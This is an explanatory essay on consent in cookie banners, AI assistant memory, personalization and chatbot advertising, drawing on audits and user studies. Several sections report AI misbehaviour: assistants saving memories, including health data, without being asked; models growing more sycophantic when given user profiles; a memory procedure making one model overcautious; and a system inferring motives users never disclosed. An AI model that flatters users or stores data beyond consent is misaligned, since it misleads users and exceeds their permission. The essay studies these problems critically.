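The model's zero point is arbitrary, so only the differences between rows are meaningful. A browser-level choice raises welfare by about $3.70 a week over the best banner. Jin (2026), in comments on the paper at a Federal Trade Commission conference, describes the gain as 150 percent, which is misleading because a percentage depends on where zero is set.

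A browser-level choice is a standing preference that people record once and that applies to many later requests. It does better than banners because it saves the time people spend on them. Discerners lose the chance to treat sites differently, but in the model that chance is worth less than the time it takes. Even a rule that refused all cookies for everyone without asking scored $4.98, which beat every banner on average. *Designing Consent* (Lin, 2026), the revised version of the paper, puts the break-even value of people's time at only about $3.10 an hour, so the result does not depend on assuming a high wage.

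The result may still be too favourable to browsers. The researchers assume that the browser's own screen contains no dark patterns and that everyone makes a choice on it. Jin, an economist, asks whether websites would get around the choice with new pop-ups or fingerprinting, which recognizes a device by its technical characteristics instead of a cookie. Jin also wonders whether people accept cookies because they fear a site will work badly if they refuse. In the model, such an acceptance would count as a sign that they value tracking.

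The model also ignores effects on people other than the one who chooses, although data about one person can help a company draw conclusions about others. A harm that appears years later counts only if people already had it in mind when they clicked. The model omits annoyance too, which probably makes banners look better than they are. When the researchers describe the model, they reverse their own survey result, stating that 52 percent thought closing meant accepting. If the calculation also used the reversed figures, the small differences between banners could be wrong, but the large advantage of the browser-level choice would probably remain.

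A default can raise average welfare without obtaining consent, as the one that came out best among the ordinary banners shows. If closing a neutral banner means accepting rather than refusing, the average person gains 7 cents a week. Acceptors and discerners gain about 30 cents each, while rejectors lose about a dollar. An economist can recommend acceptance as the default because of the average gain, but people can only consent for themselves. The acceptors' gain gives nobody permission to track the rejectors, or even to track an acceptor who closed the banner without agreeing to anything.

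Most people seem to like the idea of answering once. In the original study, 62.4 percent preferred a browser-wide tool and 13.4 percent preferred separate banners. Lin reports that 73.3 percent of respondents to a follow-up survey rated such a control better than their favourite banner. These respondents were earlier participants, other Americans and Europeans, all from the same paid research platform, so people who guard their privacy closely may be missing.

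### When a digital choice deserves trust

The difficulty extends well beyond cookies. *Disconsents* (Levinson and Pozen, 2026) documents that American law has come to rely more on consent while doubts have grown about its moral force and practical feasibility. The legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog argue that online consent is most likely to be valid when requests are rare, people can vividly imagine the possible harms, and they have reason to take the choice seriously. Consent becomes more suspect as requests depart further from these conditions.

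Surgery usually meets all three conditions. Most people face it only a few times in their lives, can easily picture what might go wrong, and know they will live with the result. Cookie banners, by contrast, appear constantly, their harms are remote and hard to trace, and a hasty answer has no consequence the person will notice.

People are rarely asked to make a browser-wide choice, and they have a reason to think about it because one answer covers every site. But the harms are harder to picture, since people must imagine what thousands of unknown companies might do. Asking less often about more sites at once can therefore reduce fatigue while making the choice harder to understand.

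An AI company faces the same trade-off. The assistant in the invented case asked for permission once, in a two-line notice that gave the user no reason to picture a stranger reading about the sister's divorce. If the assistant had asked each time it was about to store something, the user would have seen exactly what was at stake, but might soon have started tapping "Continue" without looking.

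## Memory: what users agree to when an assistant remembers them

How an assistant stores information partly determines whether one tap on "Continue" can cover everything it stores afterwards. A language model by itself retains nothing from one conversation to the next. It writes each answer from the text it receives at that moment, called its context. It can draw on an earlier chat only if another part of the system has kept the information and adds it to that text.

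### How a remark becomes a memory

Suppose that in March the user in the invented case asks for a curry recipe without cashews and adds, "I'm allergic to nuts." An assistant with a memory then goes through four steps:

1. While it answers, the model picks out the allergy as something that may be useful later. The user does not have to ask for this.
2. The model writes a short note, such as "User is allergic to nuts". The system stores the note as a separate entry or merges it into a running summary of the user.
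3. In June, the user asks for a restaurant, and the system searches what it has stored for anything that bears on the request.
4. The system adds the note to the context along with the new question. The model suggests restaurants as if the user had just mentioned the allergy.

The model does not change at any of these steps. Training future models on people's chats is a separate process with its own setting. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use chats and remembered information to improve its models when "Improve the model for everyone" is on. ChatGPT may also include remembered details, such as a diet or a location, in its web search queries.

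ChatGPT's memory began in 2024 as a list of separate notes called saved memories. In 2025 OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that synthesizes information about the user, and in June 2026 it released a much stronger version. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* explains that the new system writes a summary that users can read and correct. Some users can still switch back to the list. A summary makes consent harder to trace because one sentence may combine remarks from a dozen chats, while a saved note comes from a single remark.

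### ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude compared

The table compares the personal versions of three assistants in the second half of 2026. It draws on OpenAI's help page, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| How memory starts | Features and controls vary by plan and region | Rests on consent in the EU and UK; on by default in some other places | On by default |
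| Health and other sensitive topics | Can enter memory if the user shares them | Can shape later answers if the user shares them | Stay out unless the user opts in |
| Notice | Some answers list the memories behind them | Some answers carry a label when they draw on saved information | A notice appears when Claude saves a sensitive topic |
| What users can read and edit | A summary that may omit details | A summary, for eligible users | Every stored topic |
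| Deleting a chat | A memory saved from it may remain | Gemini stops using that chat to personalize answers | Memories saved from it remain |
| Temporary chats | Add nothing to memory, but can use existing memories | Add nothing to memory; Google keeps them for 72 hours | Neither add to memory nor use it |

Claude's treatment of sensitive topics comes closest to specific consent. By default, Anthropic keeps subjects such as health, religion and politics out of memory. The first time Claude declines to save a detail for this reason, it shows a one-time notice that offers to turn sensitive topics on, so the user has an example to consider when deciding. Claude never saves certain details, such as criminal history and immigration status, even on request. But memory is on for all other subjects, including the people in the user's life, until the user objects.

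In the EU and the UK, Google's notice lists consent as the legal basis for Gemini's memory and legitimate interests as the basis for using past conversations to make answers more relevant. Users will struggle to tell these two uses apart, though only the first requires their agreement. In Canada, the setting that lets Gemini refer to past chats was on by default when Google introduced it.

Turning memory off also works differently in ChatGPT and Claude. If a ChatGPT user turns memory off and later turns it back on, the system may build new memories from any chats still in the history, apparently including those from the period when memory was off. Someone who turned memory off to discuss a job interview in confidence might therefore have that conversation remembered later. Claude instead lets users pause memory, and conversations held during the pause never enter it.

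Temporary chats are a simpler way to keep a subject out of memory, though they aren't deleted immediately. Anthropic calls them incognito chats and keeps them for 30 days by default. Users also have to choose one before the conversation starts, when they often don't know they will mention something private.

### Which cookie findings carry over

Just as people tend to leave pre-ticked cookie boxes ticked, they will probably leave memory on if it is on by default, whether or not they would have switched it on themselves. Continued use of memory that was on by default is therefore weak evidence of consent.

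People will probably misunderstand memory controls too, just as they misunderstand what closing a cookie banner does. Many will assume that deleting a chat also erases whatever the assistant learned from it.

Consent fatigue is less likely with assistant memory than with cookies. A web user deals with dozens of sites a week, but many people use only one or two assistants, so they can spend ten minutes learning how each one's memory works. A single memory switch for all later chats is already a standing preference, the form of choice that did best in the cookie research. The benefit of memory is also easier to see. People who accept cookies rarely notice what they got in return, while a person with a nut allergy notices restaurant tips that take it into account, and can turn memory off if the tips are poor. A decision to keep memory on is therefore more informative than a click on a cookie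 banner, though it reflects only the part of memory that users see, which includes the restaurant tips but not a stored salary.

Companies sometimes ask for consent repeatedly, however. Google's Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini draw on services such as Gmail and Google Photos, requires users to opt in, and one user's article in Android Central is headlined *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence*. A company can also apply a user's earlier consent to a new feature instead of asking again. Android Authority reported in June 2026 that Gemini Live, the spoken version of the assistant, had gained access to memories of past chats. Google turned this on automatically for people already using Personal Intelligence. Someone who had agreed to memory for typed questions might well have wanted to decide separately whether to allow it in an assistant that speaks aloud at home.

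The biggest difference between memory and cookies weakens the case for consent. People who switch memory on agree to let the assistant store things they will say over the following months or years, in conversations that can be as intimate as those with a close friend. In the invented case, the user did not know in March that the sister's marriage would end in August. Memory therefore meets one of Richards and Hartzog's conditions for trustworthy online consent, that requests are rare, but does badly on another, that people can vividly imagine the harm.

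### What ChatGPT stored about real users

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) studied 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly from Europe and the United States, who donated copies of their data. Whenever ChatGPT saved a memory, it called an internal tool named "bio", which left a trace in the data. The researchers used these traces to recover 2,050 saved memories from 65 of the 80 users.

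To find out who had initiated each entry, the researchers searched the message that triggered it for terms such as "remember", "save", "note that" and "forget". Only 84 messages, or 4 percent, contained a request, so ChatGPT apparently saved the other 96 percent of entries unasked. But a keyword search can miss requests such as "keep in mind that I'm vegetarian", which uses none of the terms the paper lists. Those terms are also all English, while 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages. The true share of requests may therefore be higher, but it would have to be more than ten times higher to reach half.

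This result conflicts with OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, which describes saved memories as details "you have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember". According to the company's main help page, ChatGPT may also save useful context by itself. A user who read only the shorter description would misunderstand what the setting permits.

Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to label the content of the entries. The model labelled 28 percent of entries as containing personal data and 7 percent as containing data from the GDPR's special categories, mostly about health. Of the 65 users, 35 had at least one of these sensitive entries. When two of the researchers labelled 100 entries, they agreed with each other 88 percent of the time and with the model 74 percent of the time. With that much disagreement, the 7 percent could easily be several points too high or too low.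 The 28 percent is probably too low as a legal estimate, because the GDPR counts any information relating to an identifiable person as personal data. Even "User prefers short answers" qualifies when it is stored in a named person's account.

These figures matter to what users consented to because, in January 2026, OpenAI still told users on its help page that ChatGPT was trained not to save sensitive information unless they asked. Anyone who accepted memory on those terms had not agreed to ChatGPT saving an unrequested note about their health, even if they knew how memory worked. OpenAI now warns on the page instead that sensitive information can appear in memory if users share it.

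The model also found psychological information in 52 percent of entries, and the researchers agreed with it on this category 93 percent of the time. One entry recorded a user's fear of failure in career decisions. But many of the entries were less intimate than the word "psychological" suggests. Almost three-quarters of the psychological entries recorded a desire, a category that includes ordinary preferences. Emotions appeared in 153 entries, about 7 percent of the total.

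Dash and colleagues' 84 percent figure is an average word overlap, though they describe it as the share of memories directly grounded in what users said. The overlap was 63 percent when they compared each memory only with the user's messages in the same chat, and 84 percent when they added ChatGPT's earlier memories of that user. A false memory that repeated an earlier false one would therefore have counted as well grounded. Some of the match is also automatic, because many memories start with the word "User".

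A separate check supports the claim better. GPT-4o classified 77 percent of entries as stating or paraphrasing something from the user's history and another 14 percent as following logically from it. It found weak or no support for the remaining 9 percent, though some of those may have come from uploaded files it could not access. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana. Most memories seem to be accurate, but ChatGPT may still have recorded them without permission.

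The rule for selecting what to remember can also change after users have agreed to it. Dash and colleagues trained other models to imitate ChatGPT's choices and estimated what would happen if every message produced a memory. In the conversations they studied, the number of memories would rise about elevenfold, from 2,050 to 22,971, while the share containing personal data would rise only slightly, from 28 percent to between 32 and 35 percent. A company could start saving more memories without showing users a new screen.

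*What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, a larger but rougher audit by Garimella, covers 12,112 memories from 766 users, including people in India, Brazil and Pakistan. Only 0.6 percent of the memories showed signs that the user had requested them. About 65 percent contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a fact about how the person worked. But 23 memories contained medical records, some with drug names and doses, and two contained working login details that users had typed while asking for help with code.

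The audit also shows why checking entries one at a time is not enough. "User is from Berlin" reveals little on its own, and neither does a note that the user is a senior data engineer at the software company SAP, or a note that the user's wife, Maria, is expecting a second child. Together, they would probably let a stranger identify the person in a couple of searches. Among 577 users with at least three memories, the labelling model rated the risk of identification as medium for 83 percent and high for 2.3 percent. A user who finds each entry harmless has not necessarily accepted the combined profile.

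Garimella calls the work a first pass. GPT-5 applied all the labels and a person checked only some of them, so the examples of rare categories are more reliable than the rates reported for them. Both audits describe ChatGPT's older list of saved memories. Explicit requests probably play an even smaller part in the newer summary, which the system updates automatically.

### Does switching memory on authorize each entry?

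A user can authorize a memory entry without requesting it. If an employer tells a new secretary to write down anything useful, the secretary has permission to record suppliers' phone numbers and the date of a trade fair without getting each note approved. This general permission resembles the broad consent that blood donors give to later, unspecified research.

General permission covers only the kinds of things the person had in mind when giving it. If an employer tells a secretary to write down "anything useful", that doesn't cover what the employer mutters about a failing marriage. Both of them know what secretaries are for, and this shared knowledge limits the permission even though the instruction doesn't mention those limits. Users and AI companies have much less shared knowledge of what an assistant's memory is for.

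*Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 people in China, most in their early twenties, who had very different ideas of what an assistant's memory is. Some believed it lasts only as long as one chat. Others thought the company adds conversations to the model's training data. A few, often with technical experience, described something close to the real process, in which the model extracts points and stores them separately. Several admitted they did not know. Some participants, including an AI researcher, had never used the feature.

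People who think memory ends with the chat have not agreed to let details carry over to the next one. People who think memory means training expect a greater and more permanent loss of privacy than memory alone involves, so they may refuse something they would otherwise have accepted. Only people who understand roughly how memory works can consent to it as it is.

The most direct evidence on what users expect comes from *AI Never Forgets* (Chen, Molina and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of 20 ChatGPT users. Most were unpleasantly surprised to learn what ChatGPT remembered about them. Their surprise suggests that many of the stored memories fell outside what they thought they had permitted. It does not prove that consent was missing, since people can be startled by the sheer amount of something they agreed to. Twenty interviews are also too few to show how common such reactions are.

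Leaving a memory in place can express agreement, but only if users know what is stored and can object without much trouble. A company therefore can't infer consent just because users are able to review their memories. ChatGPT's summary may omit details, including some that are "unsuitable for the summary", and users can't accept an omitted detail by not deleting it. Claude lists every stored topic, so an entry that a user has inspected and kept can fairly be treated as one they agreed to, but this doesn't apply to users who have never opened the list.

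Some of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed wanted the assistant to ask whenever it creates a memory. Dash and colleagues found that, in chats that produced memories, ChatGPT saved one for about every 11 messages. People asked that often would soon tap "yes" out of habit. But ChatGPT saved a special-category entry only about once in 150 messages. A general permission for mundane details, with a separate question for sensitive ones, would therefore rarely interrupt users and would cover the entries they are least likely to expect.

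If a user understands that memory lasts between chats, switching it on plausibly authorizes the assistant to keep notes about diet, work and writing style, which make up most of what the audits found. It does not authorize a note about a diagnosis or a password merely because the user once typed it.

### Permission to store, to use and to mention

Even well-informed consent to storing a fact doesn't settle whether the assistant may use or mention it. Guo, He and Quan (2026), in *Before Bringing It Up*, distinguish permission to keep a fact, to use it in a given situation, and to mention it openly. An assistant can store a fact without using it, as Claude does when its memory is paused. It can also use a fact without mentioning it, for example by leaving out restaurants that cook with nuts and not saying why. But it can't mention a fact from an old chat without using it, or use it without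 having stored it. A user can therefore permit storage alone, or storage and use but not mention.

A user asks what to cook for a friend, Daniel, who has started chemotherapy. The user wants the assistant to use this detail in its answer, and Daniel would be unlikely to object. The difficulty begins if the assistant also stores "User's friend Daniel is having chemotherapy" in memory.

Such notes are common. Garimella found information identifying other people in 703 memories (5.8 percent), belonging to 205 of the 766 users. It included children's names and ages, the behaviour of former partners and the opinions of coworkers. Garimella points out that these people never agreed to this and have no way to know about it. Garimella also says they cannot request deletion, which is too strong for Europe, where the GDPR gives rights to anyone whose data a company holds. But Daniel can hardly use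 those rights if he doesn't know that the note in someone else's account exists.

A user's consent covers only the user's own claims, not those of other people they mention. Google relies on legitimate interests when Gemini processes data about other people to respond to a request, such as one to summarize an email. That justification is good while the assistant is answering, but much weaker for a note about someone else that it keeps afterward.

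People often discuss their friends' illnesses, and listeners remember. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, on which Guo and colleagues draw, explains how an assistant's saved record differs. It judges a flow of information by the norms of the setting in which people shared it. Daniel told a friend, who might reasonably ask a nurse for advice, but neither of them would expect the nurse to start a file. The assistant could keep most of the benefit by noting that the user sometimes cooks for someone having chemotherapy, without recording Daniel's name.

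A user discusses a diagnosis with an assistant, regrets it and deletes the chat. Gemini then stops using that chat to personalize answers. ChatGPT may keep a separate saved memory, and Claude keeps any memory made from the chat. Claude's older system removed deleted conversations from its summary, so a long-standing user may have learned a rule that no longer applies.

A user who deletes a chat may only want a tidier list of chats, and may be glad that the assistant still remembers an allergy mentioned there. Or the user may want the assistant to forget a diagnosis. If the company wrongly deletes a memory, the user has to repeat a fact, but if it wrongly keeps one, the assistant continues to rely on information the user believes they have withdrawn, and the user may find out only when the diagnosis comes up again. The second mistake is worse and harder to notice, so deleting a chat should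 also delete the memories taken from it unless the user chooses to keep them. The company could ask about this when the user deletes the chat. The question would be rare, and it could name the exact memories affected.

Removing a single fact from ChatGPT can take a lot of work. OpenAI says users should delete the saved memory and the chat where they first shared the fact, and remove it from the memory summary and any other chats, stored files and connected apps where it appears. Under the GDPR, where a company relies on consent, withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Turning off memory entirely may meet that standard, but removing one fact clearly doesn't.

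AI companions can bring up accurate memories at the wrong moment. Guo and colleagues interviewed 14 people who use AI companions or virtual characters, eight of them specifically about memory. One was happily singing karaoke when her companion asked whether she was okay, because she had been feeling low two days earlier. Another asked for an iced drink and got a reminder not to have anything cold, based on an older preference. In a role-play, a companion abandoned a life-or-death conflict to soothe a remembered fear of thunder.

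These memories were accurate, and the users had shared the information themselves. But the karaoke singer had not permitted her companion to bring up her earlier bad mood in the middle of a good evening. Deleting the memories would not have been the right remedy, because people in the same interviews also complained about companions that forgot things. One participant praised a companion for asking whether her latest batch of jasmine had dried.

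Reconsider is a set of instructions that researchers wrote to help a model decide how to use what it remembers about a user. For each remembered item, the model checks whether it is still true, whether the user has ruled out this use, whether it adds anything, whether now is the right time to use it, and how much can be concluded from it. The model then ignores the item, uses it silently, mentions it or asks the user first. In one test, a user wanted to celebrate after an exam. Without Reconsider, a model brought up the user's sleeplessness and worries about failing by suggesting that the user put them aside. With Reconsider, it congratulated the user and suggested a meal or a film.

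Two AI judges preferred Reconsider's answers by net margins of 15 and 23 percentage points across 400 pairs. The results were unclear for two of the five models, and no users rated the answers, so the test does not show that people would prefer Reconsider's answers. The procedure also made some answers too cautious. When a user mentioned trouble sleeping because of "that thing", one model refused to guess, although it had two likely causes on record and could have asked which one the user meant.

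ChatGPT has a "Don't mention this again" control that reduces future references to a fact but leaves the original source in place. It works roughly as labelled for users who want ChatGPT to stop bringing up a subject, but it doesn't erase the information for users who hope it will.

If an assistant never mentions what it remembers, though, users can't tell when a memory has shaped an answer, and they can't object to a use they don't notice. Some ChatGPT answers have a list of sources underneath, which lets users check what the assistant relied on without the assistant bringing it up in conversation. But OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor. A user could open it, find only the nut allergy, and never learn that the salary had also influenced which restaurants the assistant recommended.

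## Personalization: how far does an agreement reach?

Companies often put memory and personalization behind one switch, but either can exist without the other. An assistant that reads "I've just got divorced, where should I go on holiday?" can adapt its answer to that sentence and keep nothing afterwards, so turning memory off doesn't turn personalization off. When memory is paused, the assistant keeps stored facts but doesn't use them.

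### One fact, five uses

Suppose Joan turned on an assistant's memory because the company promised "more helpful answers", and later mentioned that she had recently divorced. The table lists five hypothetical uses of that fact, from mildest to most serious.

| Use | Example | Does Joan's agreement cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gentler tone | She asks for help with a toast for a colleague's wedding, and the assistant leaves out jokes about marriage | Yes |
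| Chosen advice | She asks how to put her finances in order, and the assistant suggests checking who would inherit her pension | Yes, if she can see the reason |
| Selected news | She asks for a morning summary, and the assistant adds stories about loneliness and drops others to make room | Only if she asked for such a selection |
| Targeted advertisement | A dating app pays to appear below her answers | No |
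| Higher price | A letting agency quotes her a higher rent because she needs a flat quickly | No |

The principle behind these answers is that an agreement covers a later use that serves the purpose the person agreed to, as they understood it at the time. The harder a use is to notice, and the more it could harm the person, the more clearly they must have had it in mind when they agreed.

A gentler tone is easy to justify, because it is part of a helpful answer and does Joan almost no harm if the assistant misjudges her mood. Advice can do more harm, but the assistant can say "since you've recently divorced", so she can ignore the suggestion if it doesn't apply. Tailoring the news is harder to justify because Joan can't see which stories are missing. She asked what had happened in the world, and her general wish for helpful answers isn't a request to choose the news by her marital status.

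Joan might be glad to hear about the dating app, but people can welcome something they never permitted. The company also wouldn't choose the ad only for her benefit. OpenAI, for example, ranks eligible ads partly by how much advertisers bid, according to its *Ads in ChatGPT*.

Charging Joan a higher rent uses the fact against her. People can consent to personal pricing in principle, as drivers do when they let an insurer track their driving in the hope of a lower premium. But those drivers know that the data will affect the price, and they can compare the offer with an ordinary policy. Joan would need the same information, and she would need to be asked separately about the use of her data in pricing.

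The principle depends on what the company asked permission to do, and a user's suspicion that it will do more doesn't widen that permission. One objection is that most people now expect companies to use their data for advertising, so Joan may already have understood "more helpful answers" to include it. But expecting something is different from permitting it, just as someone who expects a pickpocket on a crowded train hasn't agreed to lose a wallet.

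The EU's GDPR similarly bars a company that collects personal data for one purpose from using it for an incompatible one. Factors in judging compatibility include the link between the two purposes, the setting in which the company collected the data, how sensitive the data is and how the new use could affect the person. If the first purpose rested on consent, the second generally needs new consent, as in the EDPB's cable network example.

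### Traits the user never mentioned

Joan at least knew that she had told the assistant about her divorce. Another user might never mention a divorce but ask about one-bedroom flats, how to close a joint account and how to split the school holidays between two homes. An assistant could infer the divorce from these questions, and the user would never have decided whether to share it.

*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes Dawn, a system that infers people's motives from ordinary computer use. Dawn takes screenshots as a person types and clicks. One model turns these into factual notes about what the person did. Another looks for notes that conflict or form a pattern, and proposes a motive that would explain them. It then compares the proposed motives from different days to find those that last.

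One participant had checked his Instagram likes, his programming contest ranking and his peers' salaries, and Dawn inferred that he judged himself by external measures. He knew about each habit but would not have connected them. Another participant thought a therapist would have needed several meetings to reach one of the system's conclusions.

Nine people rated 174 statements about themselves for accuracy and depth, on a scale from −3 to 3. Some statements came from the new method and others from an earlier system that mostly reports facts and preferences. The new method's statements averaged 1.17 for revealing something important about who the person was, compared with −0.37 for the earlier system's. They scored slightly lower for accuracy, at 1.30 against 1.72, but this difference could be due to chance.

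These ratings probably overstate the method's accuracy. People tend to accept vague descriptions of their personality as accurate, and the researchers did not check how participants would have rated statements about somebody else. Some inferences were also plainly wrong. Dawn inferred that cooking with friends was a harmful distraction from one man's research, and he briefly wondered whether he had a problem. It observed another participant only during spring break and treated her holiday habits as lasting traits.

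Zhao and colleagues call for explicit consent and for user control over what such systems collect. Their participants agreed to the recording, but they could not have decided in advance whether to disclose motives they had not yet recognized in themselves. A mistaken inference is even harder to weigh in advance, because there is no fact for the person to share or withhold.

Patients in psychotherapy also don't know what the therapist will discover, but their consent can still be valid. They know what kind of discovery to expect, they hear the conclusions, and the therapist has a duty to use those conclusions for their benefit. People could plausibly give the same open-ended consent to an assistant that showed them its conclusions and used them only on their behalf. Joan agreed to more helpful answers, and her agreement included neither condition.

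*Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (2014), by Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum, describes a further problem. To infer a trait that some people haven't disclosed, a company needs other people who have. It can find what else those people have in common and look for the same signs in everyone else. The American retailer Target, for instance, knew that some customers were pregnant because they had signed up for its baby-shower registry. It could learn how these women's shopping changed and use the pattern to identify other customers who were pregnant but hadn't told it.

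Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority", because a few people's willingness to disclose something exposes the many who kept it private. In the same way, an AI company could learn the signs of a coming divorce from users who discuss theirs openly. Those users' permission to use their own stories can't authorize a conclusion about someone else.

Under this argument, someone who keeps the company from collecting any data about them is still protected, because the company needs some data about a person before it can apply the pattern. But users of an assistant have to type something, and withholding only the sensitive fact is no longer enough. Barocas and Nissenbaum conclude that consent works only when there are already rules about what companies may do with data, and individuals can then choose to relax those rules in particular cases.

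### What five days of personalization changed

People might still have little to complain about if personalization has no bad effects on them. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) is the most thorough test of this so far. For five days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three versions of the chatbot. The control version started each day with no information about the user. The memory-based version received summaries of the user's earlier conversations, and the survey-based version received a profile drawn from a long questionnaire about personality, hobbies and life events.

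Participants noticed the difference, rating both personalized versions as much more tailored to them, but most of the results were the same in all three groups. As the days passed, people felt closer to the chatbot and found it more competent and useful, and this was equally true without personalization. Personalization had no significant effect on how creepy, friendly or appropriate they found the chatbot, or on their general confidence in their own abilities. People with a personalized chatbot reported equally intimate conversations, felt equally comfortable asking a chatbot for advice, and expressed no more regret about what they had shared or decided than those without one.

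The researchers tested over-reliance by asking people to suggest alternative uses for a household item. Participants believed that their bonus depended partly on giving plausible uses. Those who had used a personalized chatbot accepted no more of the AI's impossible suggestions than the control group did. The memory group did accept more of the AI's plausible suggestions, but that is not clearly a mistake.

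The clearest sign of a change in disclosure was in the conversations themselves. The number of personal details people revealed rose by about 0.25 a session in the memory group and 0.16 in the control group. On average, the memory group revealed 3.34 details and the control group 3.04, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Both groups reported equally intimate conversations, so people may have told the memory-based chatbot slightly more without realizing it. If so, their single agreement came to cover slightly more personal information than it otherwise would have.

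The results on advice are mixed. After the first session, both personalized groups were less willing than the control group to follow the chatbot's suggestions. The memory-based chatbot had nothing to remember yet, so its instructions may explain the difference better than any knowledge of the user. The gap between the survey and control groups later narrowed. By the end of the study, people in the control and memory groups had become less comfortable asking other people for advice, but those in the survey group had not. Both personalized groups were also less likely than the control group to agree that seeking advice from chatbots is acceptable.

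These results count against the idea that personalization quickly makes people attached, dependent or regretful. But they come from paid conversations on assigned topics over five days, and the researchers designed the study to detect effects of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller ones. The chatbots used what people had told them and had instructions not to speculate further, so the study didn't test the kind of inferences Dawn makes.

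### When a profile makes a model agree

Ratings of regret or usefulness would miss harms that the person affected does not notice. One such harm is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user too much. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested whether information about a user makes it worse. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot for their everyday questions, each sending 90 messages on average. The researchers then produced a short profile from each student's conversations, similar to the notes an assistant's memory keeps.

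They then gave five models ten accounts of personal conflicts, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?" The accounts came from an internet forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The table shows how often the models suggested no wrongdoing at all when given no information about the user, and how that changed when they were given a profile.

| Model | Found no fault, without a profile | Change with a profile |
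|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | No significant change |

When the first three models saw the full conversations instead of a profile, the rate rose by only 12, 2 and 4 points. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalize, which came with the profile, had more effect than the information itself. If so, companies may be able to keep memory and remove much of the flattery. The result for GPT-5.1, the newest of the five models, also suggests that the flattery is avoidable. The researchers extracted the profiles and adapted the instructions using a method from earlier research, not any company's own memory system, so companies' memory features may behave differently. GPT-4o judged the answers, and it agreed with the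 majority of three human judges 81.5 percent of the time.

Suppose Joan asks an assistant whether she was wrong to tell her son about the divorce by text message. Because it has her profile, the assistant may reassure her when it might otherwise have told her she was wrong, and she can't compare the two answers. She agreed to more helpful answers, and an answer that spares her deserved criticism is less helpful, even if she likes it more. Her agreement covers advice that takes the divorce into account, but it doesn't cover making the assistant less likely to tell her she made a mistake.

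Personalization can also affect political information. Jain and colleagues asked two models to explain possible government policies, without mentioning the students' views in the request. The students then rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. When a model could correctly infer a student's politics from the conversations, the student rated its explanations about a quarter to half a point closer on a four-point scale. This is the news case from the table, except that the model inferred the student's politics instead of being told them.

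### From conversations to advertisements

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 21 October they were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. They appear below answers on the Free and Go plans. According to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI matches ads to the topic of the conversation, past chats and earlier reactions to ads, so someone looking for recipes may see an ad for a meal kit. If memory and ad personalization are both on, OpenAI can also use stored memories to help choose an ad.

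OpenAI says ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and do not appear near conversations about health or politics. Advertisers cannot see chats or memories. Users can turn personalization off, and then only the current conversation and basic details such as general location affect which ads they see.

But ChatGPT's memory is two years older than its ads. People who turned memory on in 2024 agreed to let an assistant remember things to help them, and the same memories can now help advertisers reach them. The earlier agreement does not cover this new purpose. A new opt-in question would solve the problem. OpenAI's help page shows a screen with both ad personalization and the use of past chats and memory switched on, but does not state whether they are on by default. If they are, the cookie experiments suggest that many users will leave them on without making a decision.

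OpenAI has been more careful in Europe. Kitson (2026), in *ChatGPT ads are being rolled out to 31 European countries*, reported the launch there in August. OpenAI did not initially offer personalized ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, describes what appears to be the European arrangement, in which OpenAI will ask users to opt in before ads draw on their wider activity, and until they do, the current topic determines the ad. This opt-in is narrower than the June policy that Digiday described, since people who decline it still see ads.

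Advertisers can learn something about a user's conversations even if they can't read them. *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* (Cox, 2026) describes two ads that the news site 404 Media bought in ChatGPT to see how targeting works. Advertisers can describe the conversations they want their ads to appear in, though OpenAI treats the description as a hint, not a strict rule. If a law firm asks for conversations about separation and Joan clicks on its ad, the firm can guess what she was discussing without seeing the conversation.

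Advertisers can also upload lists of email addresses or phone numbers, which OpenAI matches to ChatGPT accounts. They can use a list of any size to exclude people from an ad, but need at least 25,000 matched users to target the people on it. This minimum prevents them from singling out one person, but a large retailer can still reach customers who gave it an email address for a receipt and probably didn't expect it to be used to show them ads in a conversation with an AI.

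Meta uses conversations with its AI to help target ads on Facebook and Instagram, according to Zoltan's *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?* (2026). Proton's *Meta is using private AI chats for ads* (2025) dates the practice to 16 December 2025. A working group of Japan's communications ministry confirmed in its 2026 review that Meta uses adults' conversations this way, according to 日本時事新聞's *Meta AIとの会話を広告に使用 総務省WG、大手4社の利用者情報の点検結果まとめる* (2026). Someone who asks Meta AI about life after divorce may therefore see related ads in a different app, where the connection is harder to notice than if the ads appeared directly below the answer.

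Information also moves in the opposite direction. Other businesses send Meta data about what people do on their websites and apps. Meta had used these data to choose ads, and in June 2026 it announced that it would also use them to personalize its AI's answers and people's feeds (Gangwar, 2026, *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites*). Users can turn this personalization off, but Meta will still collect the data. So if someone once accepted a shop's cookies for advertising, that visit could affect what Meta's AI tells them.

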